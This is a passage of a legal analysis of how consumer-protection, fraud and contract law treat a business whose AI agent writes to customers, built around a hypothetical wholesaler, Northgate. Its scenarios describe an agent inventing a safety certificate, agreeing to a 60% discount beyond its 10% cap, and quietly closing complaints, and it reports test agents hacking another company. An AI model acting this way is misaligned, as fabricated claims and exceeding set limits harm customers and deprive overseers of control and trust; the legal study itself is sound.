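In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard". On this view, businesses will need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits applied. That is sensible advice, but it goes further than Ferguson, who used audit trails to dispute AI companies' accounts of particular incidents and did not say what records a business like Northgate must keep.

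The FTC's record gives little guidance on how it would treat a business that deploys an AI agent. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, August 2026) reviews the agency's recent AI cases. Those cases concerned companies' claims about AI products, and none involved messages written by a business's own agent. Air AI, for example, sold software that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC accused it of misleading small businesses about their likely earnings and about refunds, and the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.

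The enforcement reported since Ferguson's speech has also focused on AI developers, and none of it concerns a firm whose agent gave customers the wrong refund terms. Within days of the speech, reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan describes an inquiry into safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments. The FTC also plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

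If the FTC brought such a case, Northgate might cite a policy statement that the agency proposed in July 2026. DiResta reports that, under the proposal, incorrect AI outputs alone do not necessarily raise a Section 5 problem. However, the FTC wrote it about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' outputs for ideological ends. People who ask a chatbot a question may expect some errors, but a customer who receives an email from Northgate about its refund policy expects the firm to know its own policy.

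### The British regulator's guidance

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a first violation. Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains that this power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and applies whether a person or an AI system makes the misleading claim. If Northgate had a worldwide turnover of £40 million, the maximum fine would be £4 million. The firm might also have to compensate its customers.

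On 9 March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a guide for businesses. The guidance is not binding, and a court would apply the underlying legislation, but it is the clearest account so far of what a consumer regulator expects from a business whose AI agent writes to customers.

The CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent, so Northgate could not avoid a fine by blaming its vendor. The CMA also warns that a business may break the law if it fails to check that its supplier has trained the agent properly.

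The CMA takes much the same approach to labelling as Section 5. A business should disclose that customers are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, but the CMA does not ask for a label on every message. "Emma" could therefore tell a customer when the trade counter opens without an AI label, but Northgate should not let customers believe that she has personally inspected their damaged goods.

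The CMA uses "training" to include the data a business gives its agent, the prompts it writes and the tests it runs before launch. The agent must respect customers' statutory rights as well as the firm's own terms. British customers have separate rights to return faulty goods and, for many online purchases, to change their minds. Northgate's agent would need to distinguish these rights from the firm's 30-day policy, and Northgate could test it with requests just inside and just outside each time limit.

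The advice on monitoring is less clear. The CMA tells businesses to have a "human in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions. A strict reading would rule out Northgate's practice of sending every message without anyone reading it first. But the CMA's worked examples, on marketing, refunds and customer service, call only for regular review by someone with appropriate experience. Reading no messages at all would be hard to defend, but reading a sample of sent messages every week would probably be enough.

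When a business finds a problem, the CMA expects it to correct the prompt or workflow quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or vulnerable customers. Suppose a Northgate employee notices the 60-day error on a Monday. If the firm waited for next month's software update, it would knowingly let the agent mislead more customers. Correcting the prompt would not help customers who had already received the wrong answer, so Northgate should also write to them.

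British consumer law covers fewer of Northgate's customers than Section 5 does. It protects individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, so it covers a homeowner who buys plasterboard for her own kitchen but not a builder who buys it for a job. Separate regulations protect traders from misleading advertising.

### Disclosing that the sender is an AI

Neither Section 5 nor the CMA's guidance requires a business to label every message that an AI agent writes. The European Union and several American states have passed more specific disclosure laws.

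| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider of the AI system | The system interacts directly with a person, unless it is obvious that it is an AI |
| California's 2018 bot law | Anyone who uses a bot online to communicate with a person in California | An intent to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so prompt a sale or influence a vote |
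| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | A supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction | The customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI |
| Maine's 2025 chatbot law | Anyone who uses a chatbot or similar technology to deal with consumers in trade | A reasonable consumer could believe that they are dealing with a human |

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, with no extra time for existing AI systems. Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with that requirement, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the July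 amendments that delayed other parts of the Act.

The provider is the business that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. If Northgate buys a finished agent, the duty under Article 50(1) falls on the vendor. If Northgate builds its own agent, it becomes the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A business also becomes a provider if it modifies someone else's system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name. Being American does not exempt Northgate if people in the EU receive the agent's messages, unless that use in the EU was unforeseeable or unauthorised.

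The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange, which the AI agent may begin. An email to a German builder therefore falls under Article 50(1) if the agent will answer the builder's reply. The disclosure duty does not apply if an employee has properly reviewed the text and sends it as the person dealing with the customer. The possibility that an employee might step in does not remove the duty, so Northgate's messages that no employee reads before they are sent need a disclosure. Business email is also covered, because the guidelines include people who act for a company.

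In the Commission's view, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The second requirement seems to go beyond Article 50(1), which concerns only whether the person is told they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice might read the article more narrowly. Northgate's emails already name the firm, so a narrower reading would rarely affect it.

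A label at the top of an email or a spoken statement at the start of a call would satisfy the Commission, but a notice in the terms and conditions or calling the agent an "assistant" would not. One clear notice is usually enough, though the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier exchanges, such as complaints. It allows the exception for obvious AI only where an average person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI, so an email from "Emma" would not qualify.

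The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized businesses. If Northgate were the provider and had a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine would be €1.2 million as a medium-sized business, or €15 million if it had too many employees to qualify as one.

The American laws are narrower. California's 2018 law applies to bots on public-facing websites and applications, so it probably does not cover Northgate's emails or calls. It could cover a chat window on the firm's website, but only if Northgate meant to deceive customers about both Emma's identity and the content of the conversation. A clear disclosure protects the business from liability under that law.

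In Utah, "Emma" could answer a homeowner's questions without disclosing that she was an AI until the homeowner clearly asked whether she was human. Northgate would then have to ensure that its agent answered truthfully, and could be fined up to $2,500 for each failure. The state also bars businesses from defending against consumer protection claims by arguing that generative AI made the statement.

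Maine's law is the one Northgate is most likely to break by accident. A business can violate it without intending to mislead, without the customer asking whether the sender is an AI, and without the false impression affecting a purchase. An unlabelled reply from "Emma" to a homeowner in Portland would probably violate it even if every fact in the message were correct.

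## Deciding whether a false message amounts to fraud

A business can break consumer protection law by sending a false message even if nobody meant it to be false. Fraud usually requires that somebody knew the message was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Suppose a builder asks Northgate's AI agent whether an insulation board has passed a fire test. The agent emails back that it has and quotes the number of a safety certificate from an independent laboratory. Nobody at Northgate sees the email. The laboratory has never tested the board, and the agent made up the number. The builder buys $60,000 of boards, a building inspector rejects them, and removing them costs another $25,000. The boards have no resale value, so the builder has lost $85,000.

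### The elements of fraud

American states word civil fraud differently, but a claimant generally has to prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement about a material fact;
- the defendant knew it was false, or was reckless about whether it was true;
- the defendant meant the claimant to rely on it;
- the claimant justifiably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

Wire fraud is a federal crime. A person commits it by devising a scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods, with intent to defraud, and using an interstate electronic communication to carry it out. An email or phone call usually qualifies. The builder could not sue under the wire fraud statute, but might sue for negligent misrepresentation, the claim that succeeded in *Moffatt*.

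| | Civil fraud | Wire fraud | Negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | Intent to defraud | None, because carelessness is enough |
| Must the victim have relied on the statement and lost money? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence in many states | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Main consequence | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages | Up to 20 years in prison, or a fine for a company | Compensation |

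Punitive damages could raise the total Northgate owes from $85,000 to $850,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. At nine times, they would come to $765,000.

### A falsehood that nobody knew about

The email made a false statement about something important, and the builder relied on it and lost money. But no person at Northgate knew the statement was false or meant the builder to rely on it.

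Vicarious liability does not fill this gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that such liability requires a tort by an employee, and software cannot commit a tort. Kolt (2026) raises the same problem in *Superintelligence and Law*, using the example of a start-up whose AI agent writes over-optimistic forecasts for investors. He thinks that whether this is fraudulent misrepresentation depends partly on the agent's lack of legal personhood and the difficulty of holding the founder vicariously liable.

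A court could try to find the intent in the software. The agent's log might show, for instance, that it searched for a certificate, found none and then wrote a number anyway. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. But Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) knew of no court that had measured an AI system's intent when they wrote *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert about hacking by AI agents. For now, the builder's lawyer would do better to look for a person who knew the message was false.

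### Finding a person who knew

The easiest case is a manager who wanted the deception. If a sales manager told the agent to say that every board had passed its fire test, knowing that some had not, the manager committed the fraud and the agent was only the means. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone innocent, such as a courier who does not know what is in the parcel. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws on this doctrine to trace human culpability through AI systems. Northgate would then be liable for the manager's fraud in the usual way.

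Few managers will write such an instruction. A manager is more likely to type "reassure buyers about safety" and not ask how the agent does it. This is tempting because people who delegate to AI feel further removed from a dishonest act, especially if they specify only the outcome, according to research by Nils Köbis and colleagues cited in WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026). The prompt alone would not prove fraud, but it would be useful evidence against a manager who also knew that the board had no certificate.

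**Recklessness** covers a speaker who knows that he lacks the basis he claims for a statement. A general awareness that language models make mistakes should not be enough to establish it. Otherwise every business using one would be reckless about every message, and fraud would be hard to distinguish from negligence. A specific warning is much stronger evidence of recklessness. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it did not know they might do so. Kajunju thinks that after a second or third incident, a repeat is at least "knowing".

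That probably goes too far for fraud. A manager who knows that the agent has invented certificates knows only that the next one might be false, but letting the agent continue without a check could be reckless. Wire fraud is harder to prove, although some federal courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of intent to defraud.

**Pooled knowledge** is a weaker basis for a claim. Suppose a Northgate technician knows that no laboratory has tested the board, and a marketing assistant sees the email but assumes that the certificate is real. Between them they have all the facts, but neither has been dishonest. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew in a case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals. Courts have mostly refused to do this to prove fraud, because combining what honest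 employees know does not show that any of them intended to deceive.

Courts sometimes infer that someone at a company must have known a statement was false, even when that person hasn't been identified. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. An announcement that dramatic would have needed approval from officials who knew it was false. The inference is much weaker for Northgate, because its agent can send messages without anyone's approval.

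Northgate does not ratify the email by keeping the $60,000 in ignorance of the facts. Even if a manager later learns the truth and keeps the money, ratification only treats the email as authorised, which doesn't obviously turn a mistake into a lie.

The builder may have a better claim based on what the manager failed to say. A seller who discovers that an earlier statement was false must generally correct it before the buyer acts on it. If the manager learns on Monday that the certificate is fake and says nothing before the builder pays on Friday, the silence may itself be fraud.

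### Falling back on negligent misrepresentation

If nobody knew the message was false, the builder's best tort claim is negligent misrepresentation. The builder would have to show that Northgate failed to take reasonable care to tell customers accurate information. That looks achievable because Northgate has a finite list of genuine certificates, and ordinary software could compare each number in an outgoing email with that list.

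The claim has limits that fraud does not. A court may reduce the award if the builder was also careless, perhaps by not phoning the laboratory before buying $60,000 of boards. Some states also restrict who can be liable. New York requires a special relationship between the parties, closer than that of an ordinary buyer and seller. Illinois generally allows claims for purely financial loss only against businesses that supply information to guide others, which tends to exclude a wholesaler whose information merely accompanies its goods. A builder there may need to sue for breach of contract or warranty instead.

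In many other states, Northgate would probably owe the $85,000, less any reduction for the builder's own carelessness. It would be unlikely to face punitive damages or prosecution.

### Paul Ohm's testimony on intent

Congress has heard a similar argument about hacking. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that reports on the incident would read "like a criminal indictment" if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" (quoted in Johnson).

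The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Johnson explains that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Zweifel-Keegan reports Ohm's view that hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to agents.

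Ohm's substitution also works for Northgate. If "salesperson" replaces "AI agent" in the log, the certificate email looks like fraud by an employee, for which Northgate would be liable. But because an AI agent sent it, the fraud claim fails unless some person knew. Ohm said that the need to prove intent could limit "hacking or other laws" because lawmakers wrote that standard for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

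His point therefore applies almost fully to wire fraud, which requires intent. It applies less to civil fraud, where a manager's recklessness is enough, and hardly at all to negligent misrepresentation. Ohm suggested state tort law and the federal ban on deceptive practices as alternatives. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Ohm also urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That reform would not help the builder, whose loss is purely financial.

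Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the hearing. LaCasse writes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the bill would penalise developers whose agents hack others. Roll Call reports that Hawley also wants users to be liable for reckless deployment. Neither account mentions false statements to customers.

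### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts stop looking for intent in the software. Their 2024 essay for the University of Chicago's online law review, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, draws on two methods that courts already use when they cannot observe a state of mind. A court can ascribe an intention by presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can apply an objective standard, which measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. Those who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to take reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

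The essay applies these ideas to defamation and copyright but not to fraud. In defamation, a person who asks a language model about someone's crimes should expect it to invent some, and should take reasonable steps to check the answer before publishing it. Ayres and Balkin accept that this duty may become less strict once models rarely invent crimes. By analogy, Northgate should check certificate numbers before its agent sends them.

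The two methods affect a fraud claim differently. Northgate's agent foreseeably caused the builder to rely on the certificate, so a court could presume that the agent intended this. That presumption doesn't show that anyone knew the certificate was false. The reasonable-care standard fills this gap, but it makes the claim close to negligent misrepresentation. Calling the claim fraud would matter most in states that restrict negligence claims, or if a court awarded fraud's remedies for a lack of care.

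Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that there is no reason to give AI programs the protection that people get from subjective standards, which depend on what the defendant actually knew or intended. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant had some understanding that the messages were threatening. Otherwise people might censor their own lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. Ayres and Balkin's point is that an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

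But the company pays the damages, not the program, and there are reasons to require a guilty mind besides protecting liberty. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the Supreme Court presumes a fault requirement where penalties and stigma are severe. Slabe argues that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Ayres and Balkin can reply that a careful company would not be liable under their standard. But a careless one would be, and if courts called its carelessness fraud, it could face punitive damages meant to punish lying.

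This objection is a strong argument against the penalties but a weak one against compensation. The builder has lost $85,000 whatever anyone at Northgate was thinking, and an objective standard seems a fair way to decide who should bear that loss. Punitive damages and criminal convictions should still require that a person knew the message was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Slabe discusses, would go further and count an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from it. He would also infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, such as 40 invented certificates, perhaps, but not a single one. Slabe objects that such patterns may be hard to prove and that the approach ignores the quality of the company's safeguards.

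### Britain's offence of failure to prevent fraud

Under Britain's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if a person associated with it commits a listed fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The prosecution does not have to show that any senior manager knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine, according to Birketts' *New failure to prevent fraud*.

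The offence covers companies and partnerships, wherever formed, that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year:

- turnover above £36 million;
- total assets above £18 million;
- more than 250 employees.

A parent company counts the figures for its whole group. Northgate would qualify with a turnover of £40 million, £12 million of assets and 300 employees. WilmerHale explains that a foreign organisation can commit the offence if the fraud takes place in the UK or affects customers there.

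An "associated person" is an employee, agent or subsidiary of the organisation, or anyone else who performs services for it or on its behalf. A marketing firm that writes to builders in Northgate's name would probably be one. A vendor that only supplies Northgate with software probably would not be, because it provides a service to Northgate rather than on its behalf.

Software almost certainly cannot be the associated person. An AI agent performs services for Northgate in the everyday sense, and the Act tells courts to consider all the relevant circumstances when deciding who does so, but that test applies to a "person", and software is not one in law. Even if a court read "person" to include software, the associate must also commit fraud. The most relevant offence, fraud by false representation, requires someone to act dishonestly, to know that the statement "is or might be" untrue, and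 to intend a gain or a loss. The prosecution must prove that fraud beyond reasonable doubt, although it need not prosecute the fraudster. An invented certificate that nobody noticed would therefore not make Northgate guilty.

The words "might be" in the offence put employees who approve messages at greater risk of liability. In WilmerHale's example, a finance director approves an AI-written announcement that a contract has been signed, knowing that negotiations are continuing. Investigators would look at the director's prompts, training and opportunities to check the announcement. An employee who understands that AI makes mistakes, sees a real risk of one in the text and approves it anyway may have acted dishonestly.

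As a result, if a competitor's employee carelessly approves each email, prosecutors can examine that employee's state of mind, but they may have nobody to examine at Northgate, where no one reads the emails. Slabe's proposed offence would close this gap by making a company criminally liable for harm caused by an AI system unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. However, he would apply it to a company that "developed and deployed" the system, so Northgate might still escape liability if it had bought its agent from a vendor.

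### The same certificate after three complaints

Suppose that before the agent wrote to the builder, three customers had complained that the laboratory had no record of the certificate Northgate quoted. The email to the builder is the same, but Northgate's liability now depends on who read the complaints.

If one manager read all three and left the agent running, the builder has a serious claim for civil fraud. The manager knew the agent was inventing safety certificates and let it keep answering safety questions for Northgate's benefit. A jury could call that reckless and award punitive damages. A wire fraud prosecution would be possible but difficult, since the manager might say he meant to fix the problem but was slow to do it. In Britain, prosecutors could argue that the manager dishonestly let the agent make statements he knew might be untrue. If they proved fraud, Northgate would struggle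 to show that its procedures were reasonable.

If three employees each read one complaint and took it for an isolated error, the fraud claim is much weaker, because the builder would be asking the court to combine what the employees knew separately. The complaints would still be strong evidence of negligence, because a careful business would have recorded them in one place.

Northgate's AI agent also answers complaints, so perhaps no employee saw them. The agent may have apologised to all three customers and closed the files. In that case, no one at Northgate learned anything from the complaints, and the builder can probably claim only for negligent misrepresentation. That changes if a manager suspected that the agent was inventing certificates and sent it the complaints to avoid finding out. Criminal courts treat such wilful blindness as knowledge when a person believes that a fact is very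 probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

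## Deciding whether the message commits the business to a contract

Suppose a contractor emails Northgate's AI agent and asks for 60% off 1,000 insulation boards with a list price of $50 each. Northgate's rules limit the agent to a 10% discount, which would make the total $45,000, but it replies: "Agreed. 1,000 boards at $20 each, $20,000 in total, delivery on 14 May. Emma, Northgate Sales." The boards cost Northgate $35,000. Nobody there sees the exchange until the contractor asks where the boards are.

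If the email formed a contract, Northgate must deliver the boards for $20,000 or pay damages. If the contractor has to buy the same boards elsewhere for $45,000, the damages would be about $25,000. The contractor could claim them even after learning of the error within the hour and before spending anything. Contract damages compensate for the lost bargain, so the contractor doesn't have to show a loss from relying on the message, as a claimant in negligence like Moffatt does.

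### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. It applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, such as a negotiation by email.

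UETA defines an electronic agent as a program, or something similar, that works "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without an individual checking what it does. Northgate's agent fits this definition because it answers emails that no employee sees. The drafters' official comments call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. It is not a legal agent, despite the name. In 1999 the drafters assumed that such a program could act only within its "preset programming", but they foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and left courts to adapt the definition.

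| Section of UETA | Rule | What it leaves to other law |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A court may not reject a contract, record or signature solely because it is electronic | Whether the parties agreed on anything |
| 9 | An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act | The legal effect of the record |
| 10 | An individual can sometimes undo an error made in dealing with another party's electronic agent | Errors by the electronic agent itself |
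| 14 | Electronic agents can form a contract with each other or with an individual, without human review | The terms of the contract |

Section 14 prevents Northgate from arguing that it cannot have agreed to the sale because no human there intended it. According to the comments, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This reasoning makes sense for a stock system that reorders screws when a bin runs low, since somebody chose the screws, the supplier and the threshold. It makes less sense for the 60% discount, because the only intention anyone at Northgate had expressed about discounts was to cap them at 10%.

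Section 9 raises a similar difficulty. Under its comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, such as a computer that issues purchase orders "within particular parameters". None of the examples concerns a program that ignored its parameters, so Northgate could argue that the section does not cover the email. The contractor has the better argument, because the drafters wanted records to be attributed to the person operating a machine rather than to the machine, and they thought that people are generally responsible for the results of their tools.

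Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement (Third) of Agency, takes the same view of today's AI agents. In *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), a review of DeMott's article, Mik infers that a tool's ability to operate independently is legally irrelevant. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the Ninth Circuit has also held that the person who directs an AI agent into a password-protected website is responsible for the access, though that case did not concern a contract.

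Attribution determines only whose email it was. UETA is, in its drafters' words, "NOT a general contracting statute", so a court must still use ordinary contract law to decide whether the parties made a contract and whether Northgate can get out of it.

### The condition in the E-SIGN Act

Congress passed a similar federal law in 2000, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Under E-SIGN, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define that phrase. According to TinyFish, a company-run magazine, the Senate's report on an earlier version of the bill left attribution to the common law.

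States that have adopted UETA can generally apply it in place of E-SIGN, so E-SIGN's attribution condition matters most in New York, whose statute does not mention electronic agents. The condition would add little if a New York court treated the AI agent as a tool. If the court instead applied the rules on legal agents by analogy, Northgate could argue that the email was not attributable to the business because the AI agent had no authority to offer 60%.

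According to TinyFish, a memorandum submitted to the UETA drafters proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's own acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction and "unpredictable operation". The final text does not list these defences.

### Who can use section 10

Under Section 10, the contractor who typed 1,000 boards when the job needed 100 could cancel the order if Northgate's agent had given no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The contractor would have to notify Northgate promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the boards, and not have used or benefited from them. Northgate cannot remove this right in its terms of sale, but it can avoid the problem by having the agent repeat the order and ask for confirmation.

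Northgate gets no matching right when its own agent makes the error, which the drafters call a "system error". Unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, they must rely on the general law of mistake.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests a broader reading of section 10, under which people may be able to cancel purchases that their own AI agents make. The section's text does not seem to support this, because it covers only the mistakes that people themselves make when they deal with someone else's electronic agent. Even the broader reading would not help Northgate, because it is a company and not an individual.

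### When an email counts as a signature

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, a contract for $500 or more is generally unenforceable without a signed writing. The signature must come from the party resisting the contract, in this case Northgate.

Section 7 of UETA lets an email meet a legal requirement for a written record. The drafters give the example of two people who agree by email on 100 widgets for $1,000 and sign with their names. That exchange satisfies the requirement, but it would not if it left out the quantity. The agent's email to the contractor states a quantity.

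UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A name at the end of an email can be enough, as can a click on "I agree". A business can sign with any symbol it chooses, so "Emma" can be its signature even though no person typed it. In the drafters' example of the automated purchase order, the name that the computer adds counts as the signature of the computer's owner.

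Northgate could still argue that it added the name to sound friendly, not to sign anything. Courts have disagreed about whether letterheads on faxes count as signatures, depending on the sender's intent. A name directly below the word "Agreed" looks more like a signature than a logo at the top of a newsletter does. The argument also fails for goods that the buyer has already received and accepted, or paid for, because the Code does not require a signed writing for them.

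### Offer and acceptance

A contract normally requires an offer and an acceptance, and courts judge both by what a reasonable person would have understood from the messages. The contractor's email named a product, a quantity and a price, so it was probably an offer, and "Agreed" accepted it. TinyFish reports that Ayres and Balkin rely on this objective test to argue that a business cannot escape a contract by claiming it did not know what its AI agent did. TinyFish also mentions a competing view that tort law may suit bargains between AI agents better than contract law once nobody reviews the terms. The difference could be large for Northgate, because the contractor might recover nothing in tort if it had not yet relied on the email.

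The result would probably be different if the agent had announced "60% off insulation" in all 20,000 marketing emails. Courts usually treat an advertisement as an invitation to make offers, so Northgate could refuse the orders, although the emails might still be deceptive.

If the agent had quoted $20,000 to one buyer who had not yet replied, Northgate could normally withdraw the offer. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* that a car dealer revoked its AI chatbot's buy-back offer in June 2026 because the offer was too generous. A revocation works only if the customer has not already accepted. A merchant that promises in a signed writing to keep an offer open also loses the right to withdraw it for that period, up to three months. If an AI agent writes "this price is good until Friday" to hurry a buyer, Northgate may therefore be bound to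 that price until Friday.

### What the contractor knew

If a court treats the AI agent as a tool, the 10% cap does not prevent a contract. If it applies agency rules instead, the contractor would have to show that the agent had apparent authority to agree to 60%. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) expects questions of identity and authority to decide most disputes over purchases by AI agents.

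The choice between the two approaches may matter less for a discount this large, because a buyer who knows that a promise is a mistake generally cannot hold the other side to it. In *Hartog v. Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case, the sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece, which cut the total by roughly two-thirds. The judge held that the buyer could not reasonably have thought the sellers intended that price, given the earlier negotiations and trade practice.

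A contractor who buys insulation every month is in much the same position. A homeowner who asked for 60% off and got it, however, might honestly believe she had haggled well. Internal messages could be decisive evidence, for instance if the contractor had told a colleague to order before Northgate noticed.

However, errors by AI agents can be harder to recognise than a misplaced decimal point. The agent answered a specific request with "Agreed", which looks like a decision. It might also have made up a plausible reason, such as a warehouse clearance. The better the explanation, the more reasonable it is for the contractor to believe the price.

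### Unilateral mistake

Northgate could also ask a court to let it out of the contract for unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by one party. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another summary of case law from the American Law Institute, Northgate would have to show that:

- it was mistaken about a basic assumption on which it made the contract;
- the mistake made the exchange materially worse for it;
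- it did not bear the risk of the mistake;
- the contractor had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

Nobody at Northgate had any belief about this particular order, so the firm would have to argue that its mistake was assuming the agent would keep to the 10% limit. The effect was certainly material, since the agreed price was $25,000 below the lowest authorised price and $15,000 below cost.

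It is harder to decide who bears the risk of the mistake. A party bears that risk if it knew that its knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. The contractor would argue that Northgate did this by letting a language model bargain without supervision. Northgate would reply that it had set a cap and tested it, and that ordinary carelessness does not usually rule out relief. That reply would be weak if the agent had exceeded the cap before and Northgate had kept using it.

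American courts sometimes excuse sellers' pricing mistakes. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The California Supreme Court let the dealer out of the contract even though the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. Northgate's discount is proportionally about twice as large, but its mistake came from a system it had chosen to leave unsupervised, whereas the dealer's was an isolated misprint.

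Northgate would probably not be bound by the 60% discount if the buyer was an experienced contractor and Northgate objected before delivery. It would probably have to honour a 15% discount, because no buyer would find that suspicious. The 15% discount would cost Northgate only $2,500 more than the cap allowed, but the same error on 100 similar orders would cost it $250,000. Small overruns may therefore be the greater danger, because the law of mistake offers little protection against them.

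### Which terms apply

The parties may also disagree about what they agreed to. Suppose the agent's email linked to Northgate's standard terms, under which a manager must confirm any discount above 10%. UETA leaves the effect of that clause to general contract law. A court would consider whether the contractor had reasonable notice of the clause and whether it is consistent with an email that said "Agreed" and set a delivery date. Northgate would have a stronger argument for enforcing the clause if it had applied it to earlier orders.

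The contractor might use an AI agent too, and then perhaps nobody on either side would read the terms. Patel thinks this strengthens the argument that one-sided standard terms are unfair, because the buyer had no realistic opportunity to review them. He advises businesses to save the terms in force at the time of each sale, and to log the user's instructions separately from what the AI agent inferred.

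### When both sides use software

Virginia has a special rule for contracts between two electronic agents. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), a court may grant "appropriate relief" if the agents' operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The rule is in a statute on software and other computer information, so it does not cover insulation, though it would otherwise give Northgate a more direct route than the general law of mistake. It also does not apply when one side is a person, such as the contractor writing an email.

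The leading decision on mistakes by trading software is *Quoine v. B2C2*, from the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written by a Mr Boonen. When the exchange had almost no other orders, the program used a default price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017 a failure to update some of Quoine's systems caused such a shortage of orders and triggered automatic purchases for other traders, who paid B2C2 roughly 250 times the market rate for ether, according to TinyFish. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

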